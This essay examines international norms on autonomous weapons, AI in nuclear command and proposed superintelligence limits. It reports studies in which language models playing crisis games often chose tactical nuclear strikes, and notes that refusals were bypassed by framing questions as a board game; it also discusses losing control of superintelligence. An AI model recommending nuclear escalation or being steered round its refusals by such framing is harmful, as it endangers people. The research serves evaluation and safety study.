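The precision of an autonomous weapon should also be compared with that of the same software used with a human operator. A drone that recognises targets well could show them to the operator, who would catch some of its mistakes. Armies get most of the benefit of good software this way, except when there is no time for this check or no radio link.

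Defenders care about those exceptions. Ukraine is fighting a larger army that jams its drones, and it has too few soldiers for a pilot to watch every drone closely. A country that expects attacks by hundreds of drones at once can't have a person approve each shot at them. Such governments can fairly argue that a ban would weaken them more than it would weaken a large aggressor, particularly one that might cheat. The argument is strongest for weapons that shoot at other weapons, which the ban on targeting people would still allow. It is much weaker for drones that hunt infantry, though Ukrainian officers would probably disagree.

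### A norm that nobody announced

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international security, think the diplomats may be acting late. In a 2018 article in the *Review of International Studies* and a later book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, they argue that scholars of norms have paid too much attention to public debate. In the usual account, which is roughly Tannenwald's, people argue over a weapon, and governments come to see it as right or wrong. Bode and Huelss point out that armies also settle what counts as appropriate when they design and test weapons, train people on them and use them, and that hardly anyone outside is watching.

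Their main example is air defence. As missiles got faster, engineers automated more of the work, and operators went from finding and choosing targets to watching a screen and occasionally rejecting the computer's choice. Sometimes they have had too little time or information to do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which can track and engage aircraft largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men on board. The army investigated, but Patriot stayed in service, and operators continued to supervise decisions that a computer had mostly made. Repeated use made this look like an acceptable amount of human control, and diplomats now assume it is when they discuss how much a treaty should require.

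If that is right, each year of uneventful automation makes the next step less shocking. This is the reverse of Schelling's mechanism, in which each year without a nuclear attack made the next attack more shocking. The drafts give the argument some support. In December 2025 the experts left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from their description, and that exclusion could cover weapons armies already own.

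However, the result is hard to call a norm unless people also think it is right. Officers who let the computer do most of the work may only be doing what is convenient, and might agree that it was wrong if asked plainly. Many armies gave up mines after using them without embarrassment for most of the twentieth century, so a weapon can become familiar without becoming respectable. Still, familiarity may be enough to stop a prohibition from forming, because it removes the record of restraint that people would otherwise defend.

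The same conclusion follows from the earlier inequality, in which a state holds back if *b* < *d*(*pV* + *s*), where *d* is the chance that others discover the breach. With no tradition of restraint to lose, *pV* is about zero, leaving only *ds*. If the sanction is worth 5 and others would discover one breach in ten, the right-hand side is 0.5, and a state will let its drones choose targets for almost any military gain. A norm against autonomous weapons has to depend on stigma and detection from the start, whereas nuclear restraint could rest on the tradition while the stigma was still growing.

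### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the obvious place to write down a norm on autonomous weapons. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. The 128 parties have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

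Support for opening negotiations had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. On 29 October, as Løvold reported, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to call for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. Midway through the review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding law (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A vote for "an instrument" was not necessarily a vote for binding law, because an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines.

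Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The Red Cross and Pope Leo also wanted binding rules.

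Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Of these five, only Israel had voted against negotiations in October. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that would not have to be a binding protocol.

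The most detailed account of how the text was weakened is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, a campaigner at the advocacy group Lex International. By his account, a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what the term meant. At about two on Saturday morning the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

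The states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may be binding or optional, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty. Løvold says the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rule.

The early-morning fight over the word was probably less important than it seemed at the time. A Russian-sponsored UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced one in 2024. But that mandate called for a convention, and the Geneva mandate leaves the result almost entirely open, so a state that wants to delay can now spend two years arguing about what kind of document to write.

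Campaigners want to move the talks out of the CCW, as supporters of a mine ban did in the 1990s after failing to get one there. A hundred or so states could write a strong treaty without Russia or the United States. It wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use the weapons, at least at first, but it would set a definition and a starting date, which the norm lacks. However, those states would give up their influence over a text that Washington and Moscow might one day have signed. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, seems to have worried about that loss, since he pleaded on the last day that delegates couldn't leave empty-handed.

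### Great powers then and now

The nuclear taboo took hold despite American opposition, which the Eisenhower administration backed with its arsenal, allies and propaganda budget. That offers some encouragement to campaigners against autonomous weapons, and the October vote looks rather like the ones non-aligned countries used to win at the UN.

The differences from the nuclear case are mostly discouraging. Dulles needed someone to break a record of non-use, which became harder each year. A government that wants autonomous weapons today only has to continue what it is already doing. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before US diplomats went to Geneva.

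Moscow campaigned against nuclear use while Washington resisted, but Russia and the United States now both resist limits on autonomous weapons. China comes closest to the old Soviet role. In 2018 its diplomats said they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but they defined these so narrowly, for example as impossible to stop once launched, that an army could obey the ban and still use nearly any weapon it wanted. The Soviet proposals were also self-serving, yet they helped build the nuclear taboo. China might yet find it useful to embarrass the United States over a drone strike, but it would need a strike that people could blame on software.

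### Companies that refuse

Government laboratories and their contractors built nuclear weapons, and no private firm could have withheld the bomb. Much of the software for autonomous weapons comes from companies that have other customers and whose employees can easily find other jobs, so these companies and their employees can also refuse to take part.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when it rewrote its AI principles, although no government had forced it to. By then Google's competitors were selling to armies, and its staff had less power than before.

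A larger fight came a year later, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence but objected that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for firms that a foreign enemy might control. Anthropic took the dispute to court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that the terms kept humans responsible for the use of force.

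The refusal cost the company business, so it is better evidence of conviction than a signature on a petition. But the conviction was about reliability, which is a reason to wait rather than a taboo, and Amodei's published argument would no longer apply if the models became good enough. The government's response also reversed the usual sanction. In Tannenwald's history, officials feared disgrace if they broke the norm, whereas here the company that observed a limit lost its customer, and a rival that had found acceptable wording gained one.

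## AI in nuclear command: human decision as the line

Governments have found it much easier to agree about computers that launch nuclear weapons than about drones that pick their own targets. Most nuclear-armed states accept the rule that a human, not a machine, decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. As far as outsiders know, no state has ever handed a nuclear launch entirely to a computer, so supporters of the rule have a record of restraint to defend, which the campaign against autonomous weapons lacks.

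The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Cold War system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which may still exist in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official would still have made the final decision, so Dead Hand seems to comply with the rule that a human must decide. This is a little worrying because the official would have known almost nothing except what the system reported.

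### Seven promises and a vote

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and later pledges. That October the Biden administration promised in its review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop", which has become the usual name for the principle. The Pentagon defines a person *in* the loop as someone who has to select and authorise each target, and a person *on* the loop as someone who only supervises and can stop the machine.

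American diplomats then tried to get other countries to make the same promise. In February 2023 they included it in a proposed declaration on military AI (Washington Examiner, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*). But the published declaration has no nuclear clause, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a 2026 speech by Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association. In 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and invited China and Russia to make a similar statement (TechSpot, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*).

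China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Pakistan has also endorsed the principle, and India's foreign secretary did so in February 2026. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed the American pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January that Russia had made no such promise, but Russia has since reported to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea have not made a similar statement.

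On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations press release, the nine votes against were cast by Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour.

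The three governments that first made the promise together voted against a demand that they keep it. They may have objected to other parts of the text. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. But even without that sentence, the resolution would have limited their freedom somewhat. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice and to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It is harder for a government to quietly reinterpret its own promise once 118 others have endorsed a version of it.

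The promises still have some value. Seven rivals have arrived at roughly the same rule without negotiating a treaty, as Schelling would have expected of a rule this simple. Each also has a selfish reason to keep it, whatever the others do, because a faulty computer could start a war that nobody in the government wanted. But like the ban on blinding lasers, the rule has required very little of them so far. Few leaders want a computer to take the decision away from them, though many would like one to help.

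### From a warning to an order

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast can take much less. In that time officers have to detect the launch, identify it, and get a recommendation to the president. The table divides this process into seven steps and compares the Biden–Xi wording, which mentions only the decision, with the American, British and French wording, which also covers "informing" it. Neither text is this detailed, so the last two columns are an interpretation.

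| Step | What people do | What AI could do | Biden–Xi wording | 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Watch satellite and radar data | Separate missiles from sunlight or space rockets | Allowed | Allowed if a person stays involved |
| 2. Confirm | Judge whether the warning is real | Give the probability of an attack | Allowed | Allowed if a person stays involved |
| 3. Interpret | Estimate what the enemy intends | Summarise intelligence on the enemy's aims | Allowed | Allowed if a person stays involved |
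| 4. List options | Prepare possible responses | Write and rank the list | Allowed | Allowed if a person stays involved |
| 5. Advise | Brief the leader | Draft the briefing | Allowed | Allowed if a person stays involved |
| 6. Decide | Choose a response | Choose a response | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 7. Execute | Check the order, send it and launch | Send the order and launch | Unclear | Allowed if a person stays involved |

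A government could use AI in the first five steps and still truthfully say that a human makes the decision. Some of this use has already begun. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission. He was talking about analyzing large amounts of data, which could be part of any of the first three steps.

The most famous human intervention in nuclear history happened at step 2. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer had made a mistake and did not report an attack to his superiors. If software had done his job and got it wrong, Soviet leaders would still have decided how to respond, but they would have had only a few minutes and a false warning to act on. The Biden–Xi wording would not have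 required a human in Petrov's role. The 2022 wording probably would, though a government could comply by having an officer relay the computer's assessment without checking it.

Better software would reduce the number of false alarms, but it might not make the remaining ones less dangerous. Suppose a real surprise attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and the warning system never misses one but also raises a serious false alarm every ten years. There would be 100 false alarms for every real one, so about 1% of alarms would be real. If AI cut the false alarms to one in 1,000 years, an alarm would still be as likely to be false as real. But probably no officer alive would have seen the system make a mistake, so whoever was on duty would seem to have good reason to believe the alarm.

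Researchers call the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement *automation bias*. It can cancel out an improvement in the machine. In an invented example, a system raises ten false alarms a decade and officers catch 98% of them, so one reaches the leadership about every 50 years. If AI reduces the false alarms to two a decade, but officers have come to trust it and catch only 80%, one reaches the leadership about every 25 years, twice as often as before. Nobody has good real figures, because nuclear alarms are too rare to study.

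At step 4, the software affects which options the leader considers. Kimball worries that a president with little time to act might receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. In the survey experiments on Iran, some people who had rejected a nuclear strike accepted a smaller one when they saw it next to a larger one. The person or program that writes the menu therefore strongly influences the choice, even if the leader makes it freely.

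There are still decent arguments for using AI in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz review arguments that it could make early warning more accurate, process information faster and find weaknesses in command systems before an enemy does. Faster processing might also give a leader ten minutes to think instead of five. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends weighing each use separately, and sees benefits in planning, predictive maintenance and even human oversight. Predictive maintenance, such as forecasting when a pump will fail, is very unlikely to start a war.

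The rule also doesn't cover every way AI might make nuclear war more likely. If AI helps one country track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country may fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first, even if people still make every decision.

### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

Outsiders can see almost none of this. A foreign government can't observe whether an officer at step 2 questioned the computer's output or merely accepted it. Lin thinks that an international limit would be hard to verify and that states should manage much of the risk with limits they set for themselves. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that governments don't share a definition of human control, so they would struggle to say what an inspector should look for.

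In a *fail-safe review*, independent experts periodically examine a country's whole nuclear system for ways it could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that every nuclear-armed state should now hold reviews that take AI into account. AI weakens three assumptions that earlier reviewers could make: that equipment behaves roughly as its designers intended, that testing will reveal most faults, and that human judgement is at the centre of each decision.

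A review of the sequence above might start by listing every place where a program changes what the next person sees. The reviewers could then feed false warnings into an exercise and count how many the officers caught with and without the software. They could also check whether a leader would still receive any information if the program failed.

A state can hold such a review without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and it benefits even if its enemies don't hold one. But the secrecy that makes a review acceptable also limits how much it can strengthen a norm. Other governments would learn at most that a review had taken place, and they would have to trust a rival's account of its findings. Announcing the reviews publicly would help a little, since a government that refused to hold any would at least look careless.

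Kimball proposes firmer limits, which he calls "firebreaks", a term from nuclear strategy. States would physically disconnect warning software from anything that can launch a missile. They would not use AI to choose nuclear targets in war plans, or to work out new ones after a nuclear war had begun. They would also report regularly to a standing group of experts.

These would be better focal points than "meaningful human control". Whether a cable connects the warning computer to the launch system is a yes-or-no question, and engineers in Moscow and Washington would probably understand it the same way. Verification would still be hard, but each government could check its own compliance. There is no sign of such an agreement yet. In 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the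 Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to put their promises into practice.

### A threat that nobody can call off

A state might also want to break the rule openly. Schelling noticed that losing control can help in a game of chicken. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, they can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Fear of death wouldn't stop a computer from launching, so a leader who hands the decision to one might be more convincing.

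Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would decide whether to fire, and in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically as soon as they detected a NATO attack. Respondents in both versions learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

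They ran the experiment three times.

- **September 2023, 800 members of the public.** People who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12 percentage points higher. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, against 11% of those who read the other version. They also thought an accidental launch more likely, by 13 points.
- **February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public.** The researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.
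- **October 2024, 117 members of parliament.** Each MP read both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both, but were about nine points less willing to defy the automated threat.

The MPs' answers look inconsistent, since they were more willing to back down when a computer was involved in the threat, even though they thought that threat no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimate in that case, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had given in. Both guesses are plausible, but with only 117 MPs, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

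The experiments don't show that automation would work in a real crisis. Intelligence agencies would find it very hard to confirm that a machine was in charge and that nobody could secretly switch it off. Putin could announce an automatic system he had never built. A state that did build one would have to advertise it and find a way to prove that it works. Dead Hand was not built for that purpose, and the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could hardly have deterred anyone.

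Automation would also expose the government using it to the risk of an accidental war. Suppose the government values winning the crisis at 100 and avoiding an accidental nuclear war at 10,000. If automation makes the other side nine percentage points more likely to back down, that advantage is worth 9. An added 0.09% risk of accidental war, or about one in 1,100, would cancel it out. This is a strong reason to keep a human in charge, but it depends on leaders taking the risk seriously. The MPs, unlike the public, did not think an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake.

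States that fear an attack can also be tempted to automate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz mention two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own to deter a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin worry that new missiles will leave a president too little time to respond. If one state automated for this reason, its rivals would also have less time, and a better excuse to copy it. The rule could therefore break down even among governments that dislike automation.

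### Three models in a nuclear crisis

If AI advises on nuclear use, it matters whether its advice reflects anything like the nuclear taboo. Language models learn from human writing, which includes accounts of the horror of Hiroshima and a great deal of Cold War strategy about fighting with small nuclear weapons. Researchers in 2026 tried to find out which has more influence on the models' answers.

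In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. Both sides chose at the same time, and the actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

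In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use on or near the battlefield. In 16 games (76%), at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because random accidents built into the simulation escalated its move beyond what it had chosen. Payne concludes that the models had something like a firebreak between tactical nuclear weapons and total war, whereas people have usually put it between conventional and nuclear weapons. The models generally discussed tactical nuclear strikes as useful, without any sign of revulsion.

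GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Even with a deadline, it tried to limit the damage, for example by choosing military targets and avoiding cities. This restraint is closer to the norm that protects civilians than to the nuclear taboo.

Accidents may account for some of the 95%. Payne counts the two accidental escalations among the all-out wars, so a few of the tactical strikes may also have been accidental. But accidents affected only 5–15% of nuclear-level moves, so they probably don't explain most of the result.

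### The same question, five times over

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported a much calmer result. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival. They asked eight American and Chinese models every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

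In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. On 24% of the questions (42% for DeepSeek), a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who wanted a nuclear recommendation could often get one by asking the model again.

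Answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Averaged across models, 31% were nuclear for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since countries have different doctrines and a good adviser might take account of them. The sentences about survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

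### Thinking in Japanese

The third experiment resembles the wars in which deterrence least explains the non-use of nuclear weapons, because the opponent can't retaliate. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in a contest over an imaginary resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds are over, and the model chooses a level of pressure for the last one, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch eliminates the other country and wins the game.

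The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing badly, level or far ahead, wrote the prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each version 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four models launched.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Far ahead: English / Japanese |
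|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

When Alpha was far ahead, it could not lose as long as it used full conventional pressure, so launching gained it nothing that mattered. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time anyway. Four other models launched in most runs in every language. The three Claude models were more restrained, and in Japanese runs they almost never launched unless Alpha was losing.

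To find out why, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it to reason in Japanese. It launched in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when told to reason in English on the same prompt. The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up moral duty and civilian deaths, neither of which the prompt mentioned. Even in English, when Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

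Touchent partly attributes the effect of Japanese prompts to the memory of Hiroshima, pointing to Japanese words for survivors, pianos and even trees that the bomb irradiated. But the city's Japanese name appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. French prompts also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was far ahead, and France has no such memory. A simpler possible explanation is that the English prompt sounds more like the strategy texts and games in a model's training data. Claude also translated the prompts, so slight differences in wording might explain some of the effect, though it appeared with Gemini Pro too.

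### What a game can reveal about an adviser

The obvious objection to Payne's and Touchent's studies is that their games reward nuclear use. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Neither side lost allies or public support for using nuclear weapons. In the earlier inequality, *b* < *pV* + *s*, these games include a gain *b* but no tradition to lose and no disgrace. Touchent also removed retaliation. A player who only weighs gains against losses will launch under these rules, and many people who would never order a real nuclear strike have ordered one in a computer game. Neither researcher gave the same game to human players, so nobody knows how much more restrained people would have been.

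That objection is right about the percentages, but it doesn't show that these models have a taboo in the strict sense. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus, reasoning in Japanese, sometimes accepted defeat rather than launch, as a taboo would require, but the other models mostly did what the rules rewarded. A military staff might also give an AI adviser similar instructions, since armies generally want to win.

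The second difficulty is that the scenarios are fictional, and models may answer differently when they can tell that nothing real is at stake, much as people might in a questionnaire. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. That refusal is perhaps the closest thing to a taboo in any of these experiments. It disappeared when the question was about a game, so a malicious user, or just someone running an ordinary planning exercise, could easily get around it.

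GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation scenarios | under 2% of answers |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it one. But the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it. There may be no general answer to how strongly the nuclear taboo constrains GPT-5.2, because that depends on how people use the model.

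The low figures from Jensen and colleagues warrant as much caution as the high ones. Their scenarios used real countries, but the models chose from a fixed list of options and no opponent responded to their choices. A model that recommends a nuclear threat might recommend something worse if the opponent defied it, as happened in many of Payne's games.

Developers have also replaced all of these models since, so the exact percentages describe outdated systems. Newer models could be more restrained or less. Finding out requires testing the particular system a government intends to use, with its own instructions and documents, and repeating each question many times. Jensen and colleagues recommend much the same.

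The experiments give good reason to doubt that an AI adviser's recommendations would be consistent in a real crisis, though they don't predict what it would recommend. Its advice could change with a deadline, a sentence in the prompt or the language it reasons in. A crisis would impose a deadline, and the officers writing the prompts would be frightened and in a hurry. They might ask how to avoid defeat when they meant to ask how to avoid war.

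The most practical concern may be that the models readily recommend nuclear threats. Threats come earlier in a crisis than launches, and a leader who believes in the taboo could still follow advice to make one. Human officials often kept nuclear weapons unused by never raising the subject, but a program that lists every available option would include them. A government could, for example, require the software to leave out nuclear options unless a named officer asks for them, so that the officer would have to raise the idea in front of colleagues.

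## Superintelligence: forbidding development before the event

A rule about autonomous weapons or nuclear command still lets an army own the drones and computers involved. A ban on superintelligence would forbid people from building it at all, which the nuclear norm never did for nuclear weapons. Most of the people the ban would have to restrain work for companies. Many of them expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make the world, including themselves, much richer, while hardly anyone expected that of the atomic bomb.

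The ban would also have to work before anyone had fully broken it. If a government bombed a city, other governments would still be there to punish it. But a company that built a superintelligence might become too powerful to punish, or might lose control of it and leave nobody able to respond. People might also argue for months about whether the breach had happened. In the earlier inequality, *b* < *d*(*pV* + *s*), a state holds back because of what others will do once they discover the breach. If it is too late by then for them to do anything, the right-hand side becomes much smaller.

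Supporters of a ban therefore have to forbid some earlier step, such as training a model above a certain size, while a breach would still do little enough harm that it could be punished. But the earlier the step, the less effect a breach has. A model just over the limit would behave almost exactly like one just under it, whereas a nuclear weapon counts as nuclear however small it is.

### From a moratorium to a speed limit

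In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters, whose political views presumably differ widely.

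The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Game theorists use this phrase for something that everybody knows and knows the others know. Schelling's players relied on something like it when they chose Grand Central Station. An engineer who doubts the project is more likely to speak up once she knows that her colleagues doubt it too, and that they know she isn't alone.

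The wording describes a moratorium rather than a taboo, since people don't set conditions for lifting a ban on something they find unthinkable. The signatories also did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

A month earlier, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. In it, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' examples included a ban on AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human permission. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not agreed on any such red lines.

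Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitors smaller ones and tracks AI chips. The coalition would also forbid research into much more efficient training methods.

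OpenAI's leaders want something looser. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would be "committed to not crossing" until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. "We would rather never build superintelligence," they wrote, "than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future." The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want limits even on a well-behaved system because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared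 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. This assumes that somebody builds it, so despite that first sentence, they are not proposing a prohibition. As with poison gas, it is much harder to agree on how much to allow than to agree on allowing none. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

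Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared limits and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he had serious objections to OpenAI's preferred measure.

### Where the line could go

The table compares four possible lines by the qualities that helped the nuclear one.

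| Line | Is it discrete? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Is it hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Yes, but the number has to keep falling | They can see data centres, but not single training runs | No, because better methods need less compute |
| A limit on perplexity | No, any number is arbitrary | Only with access to the model | No, a lab can make its score look worse |
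| No AI research without human direction | No, direction comes in degrees | Only with inspectors inside the company | No, a person can approve everything |
| No company may aim at superintelligence | Yes, if people agree on the word | Yes, if the company announces its aim | No, it can change the word |

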